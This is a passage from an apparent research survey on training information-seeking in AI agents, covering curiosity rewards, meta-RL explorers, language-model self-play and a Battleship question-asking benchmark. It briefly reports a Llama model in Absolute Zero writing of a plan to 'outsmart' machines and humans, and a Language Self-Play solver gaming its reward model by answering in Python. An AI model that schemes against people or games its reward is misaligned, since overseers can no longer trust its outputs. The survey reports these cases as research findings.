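Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much error remains after each update. The agent's reward is its current error minus that estimate. The critic's task is easier than predicting a square, since it needs to learn only that the square is unpredictable. Its estimate for the random squares was within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. *How to Stay Curious* similarly estimates the aleatoric part of the error so that the agent isn't rewarded for it.

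Learning progress did worse than random moves, perhaps partly because the program measured progress on the same pattern it had just used for the update. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, the pixel turns out to be 1, and the update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards 1. The error on that pixel falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent receives a reward of 0.05. It is rewarded in this way on every visit, although the next value is no easier to predict.

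*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) gives a formula that avoids this by testing each update on later observations, which delays the reward until those observations arrive. The formula also subtracts separately weighted penalties for observing, acting, computing and storing memories. It leaves the designer to choose the weights, an issue raised in section two. The paper is a position paper and working draft, and it doesn't test whether the reward works.

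Information gain handles noise correctly in principle, but estimating it takes a lot of computation. VIME needs a distribution over every weight in its network and has to calculate how each observation would change it. A common alternative, used by Plan2Explore (see the previous section), is to train several predictors and reward the agent where they disagree, which multiplies the computation needed to train the model. Bhaskara and Wang left both kinds of method out of their comparison because neither works with a single ordinary model, so we can't tell from their results whether the critic would beat them. They also tested only the small grid, where wandering at random is already a good strategy.

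These results are evidence that data-gathering can improve when it is trained on its own reward signal. Separability in training also requires the gain to carry over to new tasks, and few of these experiments tested that. Burda and colleagues tested it by training an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using curiosity alone, then continuing its training on other levels. The earlier training helped a lot on a level with similar colours but less on a level set at night, where one of the two versions of the agent got no benefit. Even where it helped, the benefit may have come from skill at jumping over obstacles, which is useful to any agent playing Mario.

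### Mixing the two rewards

Designers often add an intrinsic reward to the task reward. In *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016) did this with agents that could see only small pieces of an image and chose which piece to uncover next. The task reward depended on answering a question about the image. The intrinsic reward was how much each new piece improved the agent's guess about the whole image, including parts irrelevant to the question. Computing it required the complete image, which was available during training.

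In one task, the agent had to judge whether statements such as "the blue triangle is above the yellow diamond" were true. After uncovering 20 pieces, or about 8% of the image, it was right 96% of the time. When it uncovered pieces at random, it was right only 71% of the time, while a similar network that saw the whole image was right 98.2% of the time. In another task, the agent had to say whether a photograph of a face had a feature such as glasses or a hat. It was right 85.9% of the time after uncovering five pieces, compared with 88.3% for a network that saw the whole photograph.

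These results show that choosing well mattered, but not how much the intrinsic reward contributed. Bachman and colleagues say that the intrinsic reward improved performance on the tasks, but they don't report scores with and without it. They left it out of their test with handwritten digits, in which the agent had to find and identify one digit on a large canvas scattered with fragments of others. The agent learned a fairly efficient search from the task reward alone and made errors on 4.5% of new images after seeing 41 pieces of each. When they gave it a blurry view of the whole canvas as well, the error rate fell to 2.5% after ten pieces.

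### Exploration from the task reward alone

An agent that receives only the task reward may still have a good reason to explore. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.6, and a second is equally likely to be one that always pays 1 or one that always pays 0. With only one round, the known machine is better, because the other pays 0.5 on average. With two rounds, the agent can try the unknown machine and then play whichever is better. It expects 0.5 from the first round and 0.8 from the second, for a total of 1.3, compared with 1.2 if it plays the known machine twice. Over 30 rounds, it expects 23.7 if it tries the unknown machine first and 18 if it plays only the known machine.

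Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that training on task reward alone will produce exploration under three conditions, which the slot machines illustrate:

- *Recurring structure.* The unknown machine has to stay the same from one round to the next, or trying it will reveal nothing about later rounds.
- *Memory.* The agent has to remember what the machine paid.
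- *Long-horizon credit.* Training has to count later rewards in favour of the earlier choice that made them possible. If it counts only the reward from the same round, trying the unknown machine looks like a loss of 0.1.

They tested this in a three-armed bandit problem and in Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes and earns more for arriving sooner. Each environment stayed the same for a block of episodes, 30 on average in the full set-up, and then a new one replaced it. The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It always took the action with the highest estimate, with no bonus for information and no deliberately random moves.

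Rentschler and Roberts then weakened one condition at a time. In the table, 0 is the average score of an agent that acts at random, and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best strategy.

| Condition | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Full set-up: blocks of 30 episodes, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Blocks of 10 episodes | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.25 |
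| A new environment every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | about the same as the full set-up | 0.41 |

In the full bandit set-up, the agent beat *Thompson sampling*, a standard exploration method that scored 0.61. Thompson sampling draws one plausible value for each arm from current beliefs about that arm, then plays the arm with the highest draw. A rarely tried arm has a wide range of plausible values, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. Rentschler and Roberts note that Thompson sampling is designed for good long-run performance, so another method can beat it over 30 episodes.

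Removing recurring structure or memory lowered the score to about the level of random play. I think this is weaker evidence about exploration than it appears. If the arms change after every episode, no strategy can beat random play in the bandit problem. An agent that can't remember the results of its tests can't use them, so a low score doesn't show whether it stopped exploring or only stopped benefiting from it. Rentschler and Roberts used total reward as their main measure of exploration, so they didn't measure information-seeking separately from its use. For Frozen Lake they also recorded which squares the agent visited. In ten trials on one grid, its visits became more concentrated on the routes to the goal as the block went on, although in some trials it never found the goal or repeatedly walked into walls.

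Surprisingly, the agent still explored in the bandit problem even without long-horizon credit. An agent trained to predict only the immediate reward should always play the arm with the best average so far. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the language model's estimates vary erratically with the details of its record instead of settling on the average, and that this has a similar effect to Thompson sampling. They call it *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. As evidence, they show that the agent's choices varied a lot between trials at the start of a block and became more consistent as it gained experience.

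They acknowledge that they haven't established this mechanism theoretically. Each trial also began with a different record of random actions, so the early variation could just reflect irrelevant details affecting the agent's choices. Such variation might be enough for a problem with three arms, where almost any early variety is useful. Finding a goal in Frozen Lake takes a sequence of suitable moves, and the score there fell from 0.67 to 0.41 when later episodes no longer counted.

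These results suggest that information-seeking doesn't always need its own training signal, but they don't rule out training it separately with one. They also don't show that the agent learned a general skill, because each test used new environments of the same kind it had trained on.

### Why joint training can stall

Rentschler and Roberts trained their agents on records of uniformly random actions, so the data already contained many examples of trying unfamiliar options. An agent that gathers its own training data may never produce such examples.

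Suppose a warehouse robot must fetch a product that moves to one of ten shelves every morning. A noticeboard by the entrance shows the shelf number. The robot earns a reward of 1 for going to the right shelf at the first attempt and loses 0.05 for a detour to the noticeboard. At first, it can't connect the number on the board with a shelf.

| | Skips the noticeboard | Visits the noticeboard |
|---|---|---|
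| Can't use the number | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Can use the number | 0.10 | 0.95 |

At first the detour only lowers the reward, so training teaches the robot to skip it. But the robot can learn what the number means only on days when it sees the board. If it visits on 1% of days, it gets one practice example every 100 days, and training keeps making visits rarer. The best strategy earns more than nine times as much as skipping the board, but the robot may never discover it, because visiting the board and knowing what the number means are each useless without the other.

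*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. An intrinsic reward can get the robot to the noticeboard, but it may also reward it for reading every label in the building.

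### Training the explorer separately

Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, trains one policy to explore and another to carry out the task. It relies on the fact that the designers usually know which training task the agent is facing and can give each task an identifier. Applied to the warehouse, it works like this:

1. The task policy receives a description computed from the day's identifier, so it can learn to fetch the product without exploring.
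2. A penalty on the amount of information in that description removes whatever the policy doesn't need. The shelf number survives, while the colour of the walls does not.
3. The exploring policy doesn't see the identifier. It earns reward when its observations make the description easier to predict.
4. In a new warehouse there is no identifier. The exploring policy goes first, and the task policy acts on the description that the system predicts from what the explorer saw.

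Reading the noticeboard raises the probability of the correct shelf from 1/10 to 1, which gives the explorer about 3.3 bits of reward even if the task policy has never used one. Looking at the walls gives it no reward. Liu and colleagues tested DREAM in a simulated 3D environment where the agent had to read a sign to find out which object to approach. DREAM learned to read the sign, but the earlier methods they compared it with did not.

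DREAM rewards the explorer for information gain, but the task determines which information is relevant. The explorer has its own policy and reward signal, which supports the claim that information-seeking can be trained separately. This doesn't show that information-seeking can be defined independently of the task. DREAM also requires a family of training tasks with identifiers, which may not exist for an agent doing open-ended research.

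*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) deals with a related problem, in which exploring lowers reward at first. Suppose an agent can open one of many closed boxes in each of 20 rounds. A quarter of the boxes give 2 every time the agent opens them, and the rest give −1. Opening boxes at random loses 0.25 per round on average, so an agent that can't yet use what it finds does better by opening none. But an agent that opens new boxes until it finds a good one, then keeps reopening it, can expect about 31 in total.

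First-Explore also trains two policies. The exploiting policy reads the record of what the exploring policy did and tries to earn as much reward as it can. The exploring policy earns reward when its latest episode helps the exploiting policy do better. In the example, an exploring policy that opens three bad boxes and then a good one receives credit for the good one and no penalty for the others. Losses that would discourage an ordinary agent therefore don't stop it from producing records for the exploiting policy to practise on. Norman and Clune found that this approach outperformed standard methods in environments where exploring requires giving up reward early on.

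The two methods correspond to the two measures in section two. DREAM rewards its explorer for information gain about a chosen unknown, while First-Explore rewards something close to the value of information, because the explorer's reward depends on how much the exploiting policy improves. First-Explore doesn't need identifiers, but its explorer depends more on the particular exploiting policy it is paired with. If that policy can't use a certain kind of evidence, the explorer isn't rewarded for finding it. An explorer that isn't penalized for its losses also has no reason to avoid expensive or dangerous tests, unless the designers add a penalty.

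Separate policies can also perform worse after training because a strict split has the drawback described in the previous section. DREAM and First-Explore use this kind of split despite the drawback because it makes the skill easier to learn.

### Learning to experiment from other agents' records

Agents can also learn by imitation to gather information, without receiving rewards or acting during training. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate records of an expert. The expert first changed some variables in a small system to find out which ones affected which others. It then received a goal and used what it had found to reach it.

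Lampinen and colleagues left certain causal links out of every training record. When the trained agents could act for themselves, they ran experiments, discovered links they had never seen in training, and used them to reach the goal. Agents that had only memorised which variables usually mattered would have failed. These agents had learned from the records how to test the variables first and then act on the results.

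This seems to conflict with the tandem experiment in section three, but the agents' tasks and data differed. The passive Atari agent had to estimate the value of moves that were rare in its data, while Lampinen and colleagues' agents only had to copy the expert. The expert's records were also full of deliberate experiments, unlike the Atari data.

Transfer to new causal links is stronger evidence for a general skill than a high score on familiar tasks. But the agents learned to experiment and to pursue goals from the same records, so the experiment doesn't show that either can be trained without the other. It also doesn't explain where the skill originally comes from, because someone had to build an expert that already knew how to experiment.

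Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model trained only to predict text. The model could apply the strategy to new cases when its prompt included a few worked examples that explained why each experiment was informative. Human writing contains many accounts of people running tests and explaining the results, so ordinary pretraining may provide part of what DREAM and First-Explore have to train through rewards. But the prompt demonstrated the strategy, and a model that can follow such a demonstration won't necessarily run an experiment when nobody has suggested one.

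## Self-play in which a model writes its own training tasks

DREAM and First-Explore each train one policy to gather evidence for another. Self-play splits the work similarly, but its proposer writes training tasks for a solver. Writing a task counts as information-seeking if the proposer chooses it for what the solver will learn from it. Learning is hard to measure, so most of the systems below reward the proposer based on how often the solver succeeds.

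### From Alice and Bob to language models

Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced *asymmetric self-play* in 2017. One agent plays two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice acts in an environment for a while and stops, and Bob must then undo what she did or repeat it. Bob's reward is higher the faster he finishes. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's time minus her own, and is zero if he was faster.

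Suppose Alice crosses a room and switches off a light in 10 steps. If Bob needs 30 steps to undo this, Alice's reward is based on the 20-step difference. Once Bob has learned to do it in 10, she gets no reward for the task and has to find another. Her reward falls if she takes longer herself, so she does best with short tasks that Bob can't yet do quickly. She also can't easily set an impossible task, because she has to act it out first.

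Language-model systems use the loop described in the first section, in which the proposer writes a task, the solver attempts it several times, and both roles train on the results. The difficult part is checking that each task is valid and obtaining a reference answer. A language model can write a question that has no answer, or one it can't answer itself, so the system needs a substitute for Alice's demonstration.

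### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Python as the substitute. A single language model plays both roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. This gives a reliable answer even if the model couldn't have worked it out.

Suppose the program adds up the odd numbers in a list, and the input is [1, 2, 3, 5], so the output is 9. The system can turn this into three types of task:

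- *Deduction.* The solver sees the program and the input, and must predict the output.
- *Abduction.* The solver sees the program and the output, and must find an input that produces it. The system runs the program on whatever the solver suggests, so [9] is as good an answer as the original list.
- *Induction.* The solver sees a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and must write the program. The system holds back half of the pairs for testing, so memorising the visible ones doesn't help.

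The system rejects programs that crash or that import certain modules, including those for random numbers, dates and cryptographic hashes. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. For deduction and abduction tasks, the system encourages variety by showing the proposer six earlier tasks and instructing it to write something different.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on p, the fraction of eight attempts that succeed:

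reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

The solver learns nothing from a task it always gets right, and it may be unable to solve one it always gets wrong. The model also loses reward for badly formatted responses, both when writing tasks and when solving them.

In the best-known result, self-play raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open programming model, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 human-written problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the self-play tasks were about Python. Models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

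"Zero data" describes only the self-play stage. Qwen had already learned from a large amount of human-written text and code, so it could write sensible programs from the start. The gain varied with the starting model. A 3-billion-parameter coding model gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter one gained 13.2. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2, less than the 4.5 from a method that used human-written problems.

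The Llama model also wrote a chain of thought about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend human oversight. One such passage is weak evidence that a model has a goal, especially when training rewards the model for setting problems it can barely solve.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed one part at a time from the version based on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

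| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Proposer doesn't see earlier tasks | 43.8 |
| No training for the proposer role | 45.4 |
| Full method | 46.8 |

Without training for the proposer role, the model still gained 5.6 of the 7.0 points. Showing the proposer earlier tasks mattered more than rewarding it for choosing good ones. The remaining 1.4-point difference is small enough to doubt, since five more correct answers on the 60 AIME competition problems in the benchmarks would close it.

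But the proposer and solver in this test share the same weights, so training the solver also changed the proposer. The result suggests that this model needed little special training to propose useful tasks, but it doesn't show whether the ability came from pretraining or from practice at solving tasks.

### Three ways to reward difficulty

R-Zero, another system from 2025, treats the solver's most common answer as correct instead of running code to check answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer's reward as 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetitive questions.

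Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried a simpler rule, in which the proposer's reward is minus the solver's average score, so the proposer loses whatever the solver gains. The table adds 1 to this reward to make it easier to compare with the others. This doesn't affect training, because only differences in reward between tasks matter. The table also assumes that each attempt scores either 0 or 1.

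| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty | Language Self-Play, basic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero favours tasks that the solver gets right half the time. The basic version of Language Self-Play favours impossible tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe their rule as favouring moderate difficulty, but it gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts.

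In practice, luck moves Absolute Zero's best target towards easier tasks. If the solver has a 1/8 chance of success on each attempt, it will fail all eight about 34% of the time, and the proposer will then earn nothing. For a task with a success probability of g, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − g) − (1 − g)⁸

which is highest, at about 0.65, when g is about 0.26. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver has roughly a one-in-four chance of solving.

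### Hard tasks that teach nothing

A success rate measures how difficult a task is for the solver now, but not whether practice would help. Suppose the proposer asks the solver to guess the result of a coin toss, and the system tosses a new coin for each attempt. The solver will be right about half the time however long it trains, so the question can keep earning close to R-Zero's top score. This is another example of the noisy-television problem.

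R-Zero itself would handle the coin question differently because it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver answers eight times, guessing heads or tails with equal probability, its answers split four to four in 27% of cases, and the proposer receives the maximum reward of 1. The proposer's average reward for the coin question is 0.73. An arithmetic problem that the solver gets right seven times out of eight earns the proposer only 0.25, although the solver could still improve at it.

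Training would then reward the solver for matching its own majority answer. It might learn to say "heads" every time, which would make it more consistent without teaching it anything about the coin. The question would then no longer earn the proposer a reward, and the proposer could move on to another unanswerable question.

Absolute Zero's checks make this harder but not impossible. A program that returned a random bit would pass the two-run test half the time, so the ban on the random-number module is important. But a program can be unpredictable to the solver without being random. Suppose a program puts its input through hundreds of arithmetic steps and returns one of four letters. If the solver can't follow the steps, it will guess correctly about a quarter of the time, which is close to the success rate that gives the proposer the highest reward.

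The examples that Zhao and colleagues describe are more sensible than this, and include string manipulation, dynamic programming and calculating a triangle's area. The reward formula alone doesn't explain why the proposer wrote useful tasks. Qwen's earlier training on programming problems and the instructions it received probably explain part of it.

### Collapse and narrowing

Kuba and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to follow instructions, using one set of weights for both the proposer and the solver and a separate reward model to score the answers. When the proposer was rewarded only for the solver's low scores, some runs degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one particular reward model, the solver learned to answer most queries in Python, whether or not that was helpful, because those answers received high scores.

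The proposer's tasks also became less reasonable. After 500 rounds of training, one task was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, one was to give instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single scuba tank. After 1,500, one was to create a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. These are only three examples, but they are consistent with what the reward encourages, since a request that nobody can satisfy helps keep the solver's score low.

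To prevent collapse, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score. A copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7 on criteria such as whether the instruction is clear and the answer is useful. Both roles receive this score on top of their other rewards, so the proposer gets less reward for writing nonsense. Kuba and colleagues report that self-play could then continue more or less indefinitely. They also penalise both roles for drifting too far from the original model, which discourages meaningless text.

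Each trained model's answers were compared with the original model's. A win rate of one third would mean no improvement, because the original model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions reached 40.9%. Self-play, which used no instructions written by people, reached 40.6% with the quality score and 40.1% without it.

When Kuba and colleagues applied self-play to the model that had already trained on the existing instructions, its win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the quality score but fell to 40.0% without it. The gain was uneven, with the win rate rising from 28.7% to 46.3% on a set of open-ended conversational questions but falling on a set of typical chatbot queries. They think this is because the proposer wrote mostly structured prompts, so the solver became better at answering that kind of prompt.

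Yu and colleagues argue that narrowing is a general problem. They report that systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero often stop improving early and sometimes get worse. They attribute this to errors that can reinforce themselves when a model trains on its own outputs, and to tasks that can become repetitive because the model's underlying knowledge is fixed. However, Absolute Zero's 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving past 200 training steps on Python tasks like those they had practised, while the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off. When progress stops may therefore depend on model size.

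Yu and colleagues' remedy, R-Few, adds a small number of questions from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions from the web. For each new task, R-Few shows the proposer zero to five of them as examples. The solver trains on both real and synthetic questions, but only those in the middle of its current range of difficulty. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3. General-Reasoner was trained conventionally on the whole collection.

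| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero (no human questions) | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With about 2,300 human questions, or 1% of the collection, the smaller model scored 1.7 points higher than with R-Zero, and the larger one scored 1.4 points higher. With 5%, the larger model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, but the smaller one remained well behind. SPICE, a system whose proposer writes questions about existing documents, also beat R-Zero at both sizes.

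Outside material therefore seems to help, but these scores don't isolate skill at proposing questions, because the human questions both guide R-Few's proposer and train its solver directly. Yu and colleagues report that the guided proposer and the selection of mid-difficulty questions each contributed to the result.

### Rewarding what the learner can learn

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed pretraining altogether and began with two small networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a tiny programming language that can in principle express any computation. Each program prints a sequence of bytes, and the learner practises predicting the next byte. For example, one program starts at 1 and repeatedly adds 2, so it prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

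The two networks have the same design but separate weights. In each round, the learner trains on the output of three groups of programs: new ones from the generator, slightly altered versions of earlier successes, and old ones repeated so that neither network forgets them. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so the generator doesn't have to learn syntax first.

Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict, but rejected the idea because a program can raise its score by inserting random bytes. They instead reward sequences that continue what the learner has recently been learning:

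r = |⟨∇L(y; θ_now), P ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|

Here L(y; θ) is the learner's prediction error on sequence y when its weights are θ. The gradient ∇L describes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The learner's current weights are θ_now, and its weights halfway through the training so far are θ_half. P rescales each weight as the learner's training algorithm does. Without P, the formula would estimate how much the error on y would change if the learner went back to θ_half.

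Suppose the learner has only two weights, P makes no difference, and only the first weight has changed since the halfway point, by 3. A sequence with a gradient of 2 for the first weight and 0 for the second gets a reward of 6. A sequence with gradients of 0 and 5 gets no reward, even though it would change the learner more, because it is unrelated to anything the learner has recently learned. A sequence the learner has already mastered gets almost no reward because its gradients are near 0. Random bytes should also get little reward, since the changes they cause don't build up in a consistent direction.

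To test the reward, Cowsik and colleagues altered it and trained learners with 1 million parameters. The table gives each learner's error, in bits per byte, on real data it had never trained on. Assigning equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would give an error of 8 bits per byte.

| How the programs were chosen | Web text | Images | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with no generator | 7.75 | 7.83 | 7.09 |
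| Generator rewarded for the drop in error after one update | 7.40 | 7.59 | 4.14 |
| Generator with rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 3.26 |
| Generator with the reward above | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.20 |
| Generator with that reward reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 | 11.00 |

The chosen reward beat the alternatives in the table on all three kinds of data. Rewarding the drop in error after a single update worked badly, although some of these runs were unstable. A similar measure of learning progress also worked badly in Bhaskara and Wang's grid.

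Shuffling the rewards meant that a program's reward no longer depended on how useful that program was. This version still achieved about three quarters of the full method's improvement over random programs on text and melodies, and more than a third on images. Something other than rewarding useful programs must account for much of the benefit, perhaps the reuse and alteration of earlier programs. The generator's reward clearly helped, but comparing the full method only with random programs would exaggerate how much.

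The main result concerns scaling. On text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and formal mathematics, the learner's error fell smoothly as Cowsik and colleagues spent more computing power on self-play. They fitted the curve

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing and E is a floor that more computing can't remove. On web text, α was 0.123, so using ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the error above the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. Random programs from the same language improved the learner much more slowly.

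A model can improve as fast through self-play as it would on real text, or faster, and still perform worse. Self-play can teach patterns such as copying, counting and nesting, but not English spelling or the capital of France, so the lowest loss the model can reach is higher. Self-play did worse than training on sequences from randomly generated artificial grammars when tested on text and code, but better on images, music and speech.

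All the learners had fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues also used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, although neither network trained on them. A learner that began with self-play did need less image data to finish its later training, 421 million bytes compared with 588 million for one that began with random weights. Those figures exclude the computing used for self-play, and the gap between the two learners' errors narrowed during training.

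### Is proposing a separate skill?

A proposer may write good training tasks because it has learned what makes a task instructive for learners in general, or because it has learned which tasks are difficult for one particular solver. Pairing the proposer with a new solver would test which explanation is right.

For a self-play system, this means freezing a trained proposer and pairing it with a new solver. Researchers could compare that solver with one taught by an untrained proposer and one whose proposer trains alongside it. If the solver with the frozen proposer does as well as the one whose proposer trains alongside it, the frozen proposer's skill is general. If it does no better than the one with the untrained proposer, the frozen proposer either learned nothing or learned only about its original solver. Swapping the proposers of two finished pairs would test the same thing.

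A frozen proposer cannot make its tasks harder as the new solver improves, so it could do badly even if its skill is general. One solution is to save copies of the proposer from different stages of training and use tasks from all of them.

Cowsik and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They saved their generator at 16 points up to a chosen stage of training, sampled about 4.2 million programs from the saved copies, and trained a new learner with 1 million parameters on the output. They repeated this for several stages. The later the stage, the better the new learner predicted text, audio and images.

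They also added up each learner's error above its final level until it stopped improving, which is a rough measure of how much structure it had to learn. Random bytes would score close to 0 because the error never falls, and a constant sequence would too because the error falls almost at once. This measure also rose in later stages.

The programs were fixed before the new learner started, so the generator couldn't respond to that learner's mistakes. At least part of what the generator had learned was therefore useful to a learner it had never trained with. This is evidence for separability in training and, to some extent, for portability. It also gives a way to measure proposing separately, because the new learners differ only in the source of their data.

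However, the new learner was the same type of network as the generator's original partner, so the test doesn't show that the data would suit a different type. The test also has no comparison learner with its own generator, which would show how much the new learner lost by using another learner's. And a generator trained on shuffled rewards might have improved in the same way, in which case the gain would not come from learning which programs are useful.

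Such tests are easier to interpret when the proposer and solver have separate weights. In Absolute Zero they share weights, so training one role changes the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two roles may interfere, which could explain why training the proposer helped so little. Cowsik and colleagues kept the weights separate and found a larger benefit from training the generator, but their networks also started with no knowledge. Their generator had to learn which programs print anything worth predicting, whereas Qwen, the model used in Absolute Zero, could already write reasonable programming problems.

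A similar test would be simple to run on Absolute Zero. The finished model and the original Qwen could each write the same number of tasks, and a fresh copy of the same solver could train on each set. If both copies improved equally, self-play would have made the model better at solving problems but no better at choosing them.

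## Measuring information-seeking in language-model agents

The frozen-proposer test in the previous section evaluates practice tasks by training a new network on them. Most tests of language-model agents are simpler. The agent asks questions, searches or runs experiments, and the results enter its context without changing its weights. These tests can show how well an agent finds what it needs for its current problem, but not how well it would choose training data. Good practice problems may not answer any question the agent has, and a page that does answer one may teach the model nothing it can use later.

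The tests bear on whether information-seeking can be measured separately, which requires grading an agent's search apart from its use of the results. Researchers have done this by scoring individual questions, counting how much relevant material the agent finds, checking whether it follows up clues, and comparing its experiments with random ones.

### Scoring a question

Suppose a ship occupies one square of an 8×8 board, every square is equally likely, and the player can ask yes/no questions and always gets true answers. "Is it in the top half?" is as likely to get a yes as a no, so its expected information gain is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no question. "Is it in A1?" will almost certainly get a no, so its expected gain is only about 0.12 bits. If the player could already work out the answer to a question, its expected gain is 0.

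Wrong answers lower these scores. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and ε is the probability that the player hears the wrong answer, the score is

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes/no outcome in which yes has probability x. The first term is the player's uncertainty about the answer it will hear. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from mistakes and so reveals nothing about the ship. If 10% of answers are wrong, the top-half question earns 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits and the A1 question earns about 0.04.

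With several ships, a program can estimate p by sampling. It draws many ship arrangements that fit what the player has learned so far, translates the question into code, and runs the code on each arrangement. The estimate is the share of arrangements for which the answer is yes. The calculation doesn't depend on what the player does with the answer.

### Collaborative Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe et al., 2025) used this score in a two-player cooperative version of Battleship. The Captain has to sink four hidden ships, each two to five squares long, on an 8×8 board. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks the Spotter a question. The Spotter can see the ships but can only answer yes or no. The Captain has separate limits of 40 shots and 15 questions.

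Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and the Spotters' answers were right 92.5% of the time. On the same questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 52.5% of the time, little better than chance, while o3 was right 92.8% of the time. Wrong answers would have made good questions look useless, so Grand and colleagues used GPT-5 as the Spotter for every model they tested as Captain. They scored the questions on the assumption that 10% of answers were wrong, which makes 0.53 bits the highest possible score.

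They tested three models as Captain, first alone and then with one or more of these additions:

- *Question selection.* The model proposes up to ten questions, and a program asks the one with the highest expected information gain.
- *Shot selection.* A program fires at the square most likely to contain part of a ship, given all the answers so far.
- *Timing.* A program decides whether to ask or fire, by estimating how much a question would raise the next shot's chance of a hit.

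The table gives the average information per question, followed by a targeting score that combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares hit. A perfect score is 1.

| Additions | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 bits, 0.367 | 0.30 bits, 0.450 | 0.47 bits, 0.716 |
| Question selection | 0.47 bits, 0.393 | 0.48 bits, 0.471 | 0.50 bits, 0.698 |
| Shot selection | 0.27 bits, 0.685 | 0.35 bits, 0.727 | 0.47 bits, 0.708 |
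| Both | 0.48 bits, 0.741 | 0.50 bits, 0.753 | 0.50 bits, 0.722 |
| Both, with timing | 0.49 bits, 0.764 | 0.51 bits, 0.782 | not tested |

People averaged 0.35 bits of information gain per question and a targeting score of 0.615. By these measures, GPT-5 asked better questions than people did, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout asked worse ones. The information gain was zero for 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, compared with 2.8% of people's.

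Question selection nearly doubled the information in Llama 4 Scout's questions but raised its targeting score by only 0.026. Shot selection barely changed the questions but raised the score by 0.318. With all three additions, Llama 4 Scout beat people on 82% of matched boards, up from 8%, and beat GPT-5 on 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the additions, and Grand and colleagues suggest it may already do something similar internally.

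A program that asked no questions and always fired at the most likely square scored 0.614, about the same as the people and far better than GPT-4o did after asking 14 questions. When the program chose shots using the answers to GPT-4o's questions, its score rose to 0.727. The answers gave useful information that GPT-4o couldn't turn into accurate shots, so its final score alone doesn't show the value of its questions.

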